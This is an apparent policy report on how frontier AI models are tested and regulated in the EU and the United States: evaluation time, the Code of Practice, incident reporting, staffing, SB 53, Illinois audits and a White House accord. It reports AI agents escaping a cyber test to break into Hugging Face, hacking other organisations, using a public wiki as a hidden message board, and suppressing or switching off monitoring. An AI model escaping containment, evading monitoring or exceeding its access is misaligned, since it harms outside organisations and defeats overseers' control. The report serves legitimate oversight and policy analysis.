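AISI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. METR had ten business days with later Anthropic models, half the 20-day guideline. With three weeks or less, evaluators can run tests they already have, but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Inspect and a finished range let evaluators do more in a short time, but don't help much when a model has a new ability that no existing test covers.

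Extra information helps a team little if it has no time to read it. But deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline, because a team that can see the model's word probabilities needs fewer runs to get a precise estimate.

A longer test has a drawback too, since the developer may change the model during those four weeks and release a different version from the one the evaluators tested. One solution is to test an early version thoroughly and then repeat a sample of the tests on the final one. The developer then has to allow a few days between finishing the model and launching it.

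## The European Union: what model providers must have in place and report

AISI can test a model only with the developer's permission. The European Union, by contrast, legally requires companies that offer the most powerful models there to test them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to demand these companies' records, evaluate their models and fine them. Its AI Office does most of this work.

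### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, a company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name is a provider. The online shop with the customer-service bot isn't a provider as long as it only uses a supplier's model. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep documents for the authorities and for businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

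Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Their providers must:

- evaluate the model, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

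The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Article 55 makes red-teaming compulsory but doesn't say how much is enough. The detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Providers can sign and follow the Code or comply with the law in another way. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The part of the Code about testing is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society, and assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

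Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights.

### The testing team

Appendix 3.4 of the Code lists what the people who run the evaluations need.

| Need | What the Code specifies |
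|---|---|
| Qualifications | Technical skill combined with knowledge of the risk. Examples are a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years' work in a directly relevant field |
| Access | Adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, its internal activity, raw outputs and written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards |
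| Information | As appropriate, the model's specifications and standing instructions, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results |
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods |
| Computing budget | Enough for long runs, several runs at once, and repeats |
| Staff and engineering | Adequate staff, plus engineers to find and fix bugs or refusals that make the model look weaker than it is |

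The Code sets no minimum number of testers or hours of computing time, and it gives the 20 days only as an example. Compliance is therefore much harder to check than it is with China's fixed minimums. But a fixed number would have gone out of date quickly. A computing budget that was generous in July 2025 would probably be too small for a test as demanding as AISI's Zero Energy range.

Appendix 3.2 ties the testing effort to the threat. The team must be at least as good at bringing out the model's abilities as the attackers it is considering. If those attackers could use a week of computing time, a one-hour test isn't enough.

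The engineering budget may be the most useful item in the table, because a provider could use it to fix tools like those that hampered Anthropic's exercise on bacteriophages and rare-earth elements, and then repeat the test.

### Outside evaluators and two ways to do without them

A company's own tests aren't enough under the Code. Appendix 3.5 also requires evaluations by qualified outsiders, who must know the risk, have experience of running evaluations, keep their systems secure and agree to protect confidential information. The company has to give them adequate access, information and time, so the 20-day guideline covers them too. (The access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed are one reading of these terms.)

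These evaluators can't be financially, operationally or managerially dependent on the provider. It isn't obvious what counts as dependence. METR, for instance, accepts free computing credits from developers, and a small testing firm might get most of its income from a single developer. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on the subject.

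One of the two exemptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the whole process or was on the market before the Code. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must have no reason to expect new dangers. A cheaper version of an old model might qualify, but a new flagship usually won't, because companies release flagships to outscore earlier ones.

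The other exemption applies when a company looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The company must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so this could happen often. An auditor could check whether the search was serious by comparing the date of the call with the planned launch date and asking evaluators who turned the work down what terms the company offered.

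After a model launches, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This benefits outside evaluators because their right to publish doesn't depend on the company's interest in a smooth launch.

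### What goes into a Model Report

A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report for each model, though one report may cover several related models. The report describes the model and its versions, how the company tested it and what safeguards it has. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explains how their views affected the decision to go ahead.

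Measure 7.3 sets out the evidence on testing. For each evaluation relevant to a systemic risk, the company must provide:

- all the results, with a description of the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation;
- comparisons between model versions and, where possible, with human performance;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks;
- the access and resources that the internal and external testers had.

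Developers choose which results to include in a system card, but a signatory that hides an unfavourable result from the AI Office is breaking a specific commitment to report all of them.

Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like but too few to check it. If a tool crashed in 5% of an evaluation's runs and the scorer counted every crash as a safe answer, there would be a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that five random samples included no crashed run. The AI Office would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It can request them, but it first has to suspect that something is wrong. It would also help if the AI Office chose which runs to look at, because otherwise the company picks the supposedly random sample itself.

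Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify its view that the risks are acceptable and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. A good Model Report should therefore contain an answer to the kind of question Mowshowitz raised about Anthropic's threshold for Mythos 5.2, but that answer would go to the AI Office. The public gets at most a summary, without commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken the safeguards.

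### Deadlines

| What the company sends | When |
|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework, its general policy on systemic risk | Within five business days of approving it |
| Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market |
| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of approving the update |
| Routine update for its most capable models | At least every six months |

The company can send the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must still send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and anything that changes the wider picture of risk. The detailed test results could therefore arrive three weeks after the public starts using the model. Even when the full report is on time, the AI Office has no guaranteed time to read it before launch, because the Code sets no waiting period after delivery.

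Changes to a model already on sale can matter more than the six-month update. If a company plans to retrain the model, connect it to new tools or let it use more computing time, and this would seriously undermine the earlier safety case, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. For a developer that improves its models every few weeks, it matters a great deal who decides whether a change is big enough to require this, and whether that person records the decision.

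Incidents have tighter deadlines, which start when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules on fundamental rights | 15 days |

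A company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects a causal link. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it, and the root cause analysis can follow later. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolution.

The Code's drafters warn that the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time anyone notices an incident. A company may miss a five-day deadline if its engineers first have to find out which model was running. Signatories must keep incident records for at least five years, and evaluation records for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

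### Four responsibilities

Measure 8.1 requires companies to decide who is responsible for systemic risk at each level of the organisation. A company complies if it adopts all of the arrangement the measure describes, to the extent appropriate for its risks.

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight of the whole process | A board committee or an independent body |
| Ownership: managing the risks and the response to incidents | The executives who run research or products, and managers below them |
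| Support and monitoring, which includes risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance: telling the board whether the process works | For example, the head of internal audit |

The third row matters most for a red team. The red team's results should go to an executive who isn't responsible for the product being launched. A chief risk officer can still give in to the chief executive, but an auditor can at least ask for the officer's written advice.

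Measure 8.2 adds that these people need enough staff, money, information and computing power. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how to interpret both measures. It compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which it found most in need of clarification. It covers resources in less depth. A company can therefore show fairly easily that it has filled the four roles, but whether the person in charge of monitoring needs five staff or fifty remains a matter of judgement.

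### Estimating the work: 240 team-days

The 20-day guideline allows a rough estimate of the testing time. Take a company that makes three major releases a year and gives each of the four specified risks its own 20-day evaluation:

4 risks × 3 releases × 20 business days = 240 team-days a year

A single team would need more than a working year for these evaluations, and each release would wait 80 business days, or 16 weeks. If four specialised teams work in parallel, each spends 60 days a year on the evaluations and the wait falls to four weeks per release. With five people in each team, the work takes 1,200 person-days a year, equivalent to between five and six full-time staff.

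This estimate, which sounds manageable for a frontier developer, leaves out a lot of work. It includes one 20-day block per risk, but a cyber evaluation might need an automated test, a long exercise on a simulated network and a separate attack on the safeguards. If every risk needed three such blocks, one after another, each team would need 180 days a year. The estimate also depends on usable tests already existing, and a new one can take months to build, as Zero Energy did.

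Nor does it include:

- the lighter checks that the Code requires at set points during training;
- systemic risks other than the four specified ones;
- a second round of testing if the first shows an unacceptable risk;
- help for the outside evaluators, who need accounts, documents and someone to answer their questions;
- the Model Report itself, its updates and any incident reports.

Some of these jobs fall to the same people at the same time. A serious incident in the third week of an evaluation could pull the cyber specialists off a test that the launch depends on. A company that plans for exactly 60 days per team has no spare time to absorb the interruption.

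The estimate could be too high because a company doesn't have to repeat earlier work that still applies. For example, a release that changes only the model's writing style might not need another 20 days of biology tests.

### Industry's objections

Not all providers welcomed the Code. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, called the burden on providers disproportionate. The rules on testers' credentials and frequent reports are among the easiest parts to criticise as disproportionate.

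The case against requiring credentials is fairly strong, because good red-teamers often learn by breaking systems, and a strict demand for doctorates or long careers would shrink a pool that is already too small. The final text calls its qualifications "indicative" and accepts equivalent research or engineering experience. In a new field, time spent studying it or working in a closely related one can replace the three years, so a former network security tester could qualify for the cyber team. But almost any team can argue that its experience is equivalent, and the AI Office would have to judge from CVs and past work.

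The objection to frequent reports is that they take time away from testing, since the same people often do both. The final text eases the reporting load by letting companies refer to documents they have already sent and letting smaller companies give less detail. Companies can also skip the six-month update if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable one in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

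These exceptions remove most of the pointless paperwork. They help much less when a developer releases a stronger model every two months, since each one needs a new assessment. But old results are least reliable when the new model is stronger, so it is hard to see how the Code could require less in that case and still serve its purpose.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of its models' cybersecurity skills, the models escaped the test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Modele AI de la OpenAI au compromis, în timpul unei evaluări interne* (Pană, 2026) reported on 22 July that the models had compromised production systems, which run Hugging Face's live service.

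This was a failure of containment. Testers who ask a model to hack have to assume that it will also attack the test environment. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI also lost control of agents in its own cyber tests, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. So the problem isn't limited to one company. Testers want realistic conditions, which often means giving models powerful tools and some connection to the outside, and both make an escape more harmful.

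The Code covers this danger only partly. Its security rules mention sandboxes as a way to stop a model from copying itself out, but a model can break into another company without copying itself anywhere. The Code's rules on loss of control apply more directly, though they don't describe how to isolate a cyber test.

#### What OpenAI reported, and when

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in and also disclosed it publicly. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post", according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The dates of the notification and the blog post would show whether he was right.

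The record on other incidents is worse. In May, OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. This became public only in September, when independent security researchers published their findings. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw.

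OpenAI's agents also used a German-language wiki as a message board. Accounts differ on whether the company reported this. Cornelißen writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report, while Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI hadn't reported the incident. Cornelißen adds that OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew of the incident weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

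The Act doesn't make clear how bad an incident has to be to count as "serious". Under the Code, an event that could have become a serious incident but didn't is a "near miss", which has no five-day deadline. A near miss may require an update to the Model Report, but the company first decides which label applies. If OpenAI was right about RubyGems, it may have had nothing to report. Outsiders would need the agents' logs to check, and in this case they first had to discover the incident themselves.

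In mid-September OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster. A lawsuit against the company over the Hugging Face break-in asks a court to stop its agents from hacking again. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

#### Does the Act cover a model under test?

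The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover testing before release. If they are right, a company would have no duty under the Act to report serious damage that an unreleased model caused during a test.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that the law may not cover future incidents of this kind. Herbosch sits on the panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office.

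Signatories have a weaker case for using the exclusion because the Code commits them to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the Code takes its basic definitions from the Act, so signatories could still make the same argument. This gap is awkward because cyber tests are most dangerous when a model is new and nobody yet knows what it can do.

### Enforcement since August 2026

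The duties on providers have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or have others test it, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers, or for refusing access to a model.

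The practical rules for testing followed on 10 August in the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover how providers must grant access, how the Commission appoints independent experts and how a case that may lead to a fine proceeds.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission's safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice and how they monitor a model after release.

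More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, and some reports give that figure for the whole exercise. The safety questions went to a smaller group. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents. Constantin, citing the Euronews report, writes that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) also reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. According to Virkkunen, one of the topics was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

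By late November the Commission was asking companies for more information about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what each company had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The AI Office still had to ask how many incidents there had been four months after the Hugging Face incident, which suggests that the companies' earlier reports hadn't given it a full picture.

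A formal request makes a company's answers somewhat stronger evidence, because the company can now be fined if they are misleading, but the answers are still unverified. To check whether the company complies, the Commission can compare its answers with logs or test the model itself. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could recall models "in extreme cases". The Commission would need solid evidence of its own before recalling a product with millions of users.

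### Can the AI Office read what it receives?

According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's members have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the unit and 200 to implement the whole Act. AISI, which has no law to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff.

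Whether 40 people are enough depends on what they do with each report. If ten providers each made three major releases a year and sent a Model Report for each release, there would be 30 reports a year. Forty people working 220 days a year have 8,800 person-days.

| What the unit does with each report | Person-days per report | Total for 30 reports | Share of the unit's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two specialists read it for 20 days | 40 | 1,200 | 14% |
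| The unit tests one risk itself | 143 | 4,290 | 49% |
| The unit tests all four risks itself | 572 | 17,160 | 195% |

The 143 days are Ofcom's estimate for testing one chatbot for one harm, so they are only a stand-in for a serious test of biological or cyber risks, which could take much longer. But even if the estimate is poor, the difference between the rows is large enough to show that the unit can read every report carefully but can't repeat most of the tests. The unit also has to deal with incident reports, information requests and guidance.

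The number of reports may grow too. The Code's drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find other ways to limit the strictest duties to the most advanced models. Reading 200 reports at 40 person-days each would take 8,000 person-days, nearly all of the unit's time.

The AI Office has some help. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 independent experts, who held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control. Most of them work in academia, so they can advise on a difficult case but can't replace full-time staff. Cornelißen notes that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.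 An employee who reports that their company left out a bad result could save the unit weeks of work.

Hiring may be harder than finding the money. In July 2025, the drafters praised AISI for approaching candidates directly, paying well above normal government rates and recruiting quickly. They warned that the Commission would lose people to such institutes if it kept to its usual procedures. They also thought the AI Office's staff spent so much time on urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of tracking where the technology was going. At that point, the office did not yet have any incidents to investigate or requests to enforce.

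Uuk's newsletter summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers make the related complaint that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, but the staffing figures support the point.

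The unit could realistically start with random checks. If it picked six of the 30 reports at random each year and retested one risk in each, it would need about 860 person-days, or a tenth of its time. A provider with three reports would have roughly an even chance of at least one check a year. Because the provider wouldn't know which report or risk the AI Office would choose, it would have a reason to keep all its records in order.

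## The United States: published reports, state audit laws and the White House Accord

In the United States, the binding rules on frontier models come mainly from the states, while the federal government has relied on voluntary promises. California acted first, with a law that requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety policy but lets them decide how much testing to promise in it. The EU's Code of Practice gives developers less choice over how much testing they do.

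### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the law, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Any company that trains one is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

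Large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

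The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using a model inside the company. SB 53 doesn't set the thresholds or require a minimum amount of outside assessment.

| What the company produces | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework (large developers) | Review at least once a year; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days | The public |
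| Transparency report | By the time the model is released | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | The Office of Emergency Services; exempt from public-records requests |
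| Warning of an imminent risk of death or serious injury from such an incident | Within 24 hours | The police or another suitable authority |

A system card counts as a transparency report if it contains the required information. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how far outside evaluators took part. The state doesn't routinely receive the full results behind these summaries, whereas the European AI Office receives them in a Model Report.

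The transparency report is due only when a company makes a model available to others. OpenAI therefore wouldn't have needed one for GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it shelved in September. If staff kept using that model, the state would learn about the risks from a confidential quarterly summary.

Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 has no general rule on keeping test logs, whereas signatories of the EU Code must keep evaluation records for at least ten years. A Californian developer could therefore publish an accurate summary and delete the logs behind it, leaving an investigator with little to check.

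The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with 3% under the EU's AI Act. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that misses an incident deadline breaks the law but doesn't face this fine.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which would include many red-teamers. They can report a violation or a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, and their employer may not retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. Disclosures by employees may be the most likely way for the state to hear about a test that managers stopped or left out of a report.

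### The break-in that California's law didn't cover

The first big test of incident reporting was the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped an internal cyber test. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the break-in serious enough to require a report under SB 53.

The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident, under which the theft of a model's parameters or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. An incident in which nobody is hurt counts only if it causes harm on the catastrophic scale, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

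The deception category could still cover some later events. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Whether that was reportable depends on how much it increased the risk of a catastrophe, which OpenAI would have been the first to assess.

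Another weakness of the deadline is that the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time to report. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack days later, and only because Hugging Face told it.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that the company had once opposed the law and was the first major AI lab to request changes. Its proposal would require developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This wording fits the Hugging Face break-in well, but it might not cover an attack that shut down a service without exposing anything confidential, or agents that used someone else's wiki as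 a message board.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote that bill and the narrower SB 53, told Pho that passing the narrower law had been a mistake. The strongest argument for SB 53 is that lawmakers don't yet know which rules work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy without writing ineffective rules into law too early. But a law meant to gather evidence should at least collect reports of the incidents under debate, and the Carnegie report concludes that California needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious ones.

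### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 more than once. OpenAI denies this and says it is confident it complies.

The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February. It was the first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project argued that the rating required extra safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

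OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and that internal experts agreed. But OpenAI admitted that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought that the wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it.

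OpenAI may always have intended this reading, but it would be more convincing if the company had clarified the wording before the launch instead of in the safety report released with the model. SB 53 does little to discourage late clarification, because a developer could make a material change to its framework on launch day and publish it up to 30 days later.

The second accusation concerns missing risk tiers. In May OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 requires. In it the company undertook to assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each category. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra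 in September.

OpenAI told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. It published assessments of these models under the Preparedness Framework, including the unflattering "Critical" cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's defence is therefore reasonable for cyber risk, but it is much weaker for loss of control because, as the Midas Project points out, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk.

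Either OpenAI assigned the missing tiers privately, in which case it seems to have left results out of its transparency reports, or it never assigned them, in which case it seems not to have followed its framework. An auditor with access to the company's files could quickly find out which, but nobody outside OpenAI had that access. The possible fine is also hard to predict, because SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. For three releases with four missing tiers each, the maximum could be $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier does.

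The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating the February accusation. It opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

#### The state's lawsuit

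On 16 November California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

The complaint alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, and that it broke its internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If none of those cases caused injury or met the other conditions in SB 53, the law did not require OpenAI to report them.

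OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since July OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from their instructions. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, but according to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

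No court has yet tested these allegations, but the dispute over documents is useful evidence about SB 53 whichever side wins. Almost a year after the law took effect, the state was using subpoenas and a lawsuit under older laws to find out how often a developer had lost control of its agents.

### Three states prepare for outside auditors

Lawmakers answered opponents of SB 53 by dropping a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill. The analysis records that they also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

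Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in early July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois became the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require them to hire an outside auditor.

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* identifies Illinois, California and Virginia. Of the three, only Illinois requires audits. New York's law, which doesn't require them, isn't included.

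| State | What the law does | What the auditor must check | From when | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois (SB 315) | Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year | Whether the developer complies with the Act, which includes carrying out its own framework | 1 January 2028 | The Act has rules on reporting and publishing the results |
| California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | A state agency brings together working groups to write standards for auditors; the state sets up a register and bans unregistered AI auditors | Nothing yet | No audit duty | No audit duty |
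| Virginia (HB 797) | A legislative commission studies how to license auditors | Nothing yet | No audit duty; a licensing bill could follow in early 2027 | No audit duty |

The Transparency Coalition campaigns for such laws, and its staff offered wording for the Illinois bill and testified on the Californian ones. Its word "foundation" fairly describes the approach in California and Virginia, where the state is deciding who may do audits before requiring any. That order makes sense, because if Illinois finds in 2028 that there are too few good auditors, companies there will already be legally required to hire one.

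The main Illinois duties begin on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits do. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results, so the public should see at least part of what the auditor finds.

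Illinois also allows much less time to report incidents. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

A developer that operates in both states and the EU may therefore have to report the same serious cyberattack within 72 hours in Illinois, five days in the EU and 15 days in California. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) advises companies to set up internal procedures for escalating incidents. A company will probably plan for the shortest deadline, so someone on call, including at weekends, must know how to identify the model, save its logs and reach a lawyer.

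### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a safety agreement with the Trump administration. Microsoft, which has a long-established red team, did not sign. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

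The original text had no dates. The companies agreed on dates with the administration in early December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company has promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
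| A public plan, with dates, for building technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards inside the company for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A first compliance review by independent board members, if possible | 31 January 2027 |

Most of these dates are for starting work. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the board meeting is only an aim. A company could meet every date by signing a contract in December and still not receive its first audit report until 2028.

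The order of these steps is also odd. Companies hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so some may have to agree the scope of an audit before they have written the standards the auditor will check. The board committee may also meet on the day the standards take effect, when its members can confirm that the standards exist but can't have much evidence that anyone follows them. A second board meeting in the summer would be far more informative.

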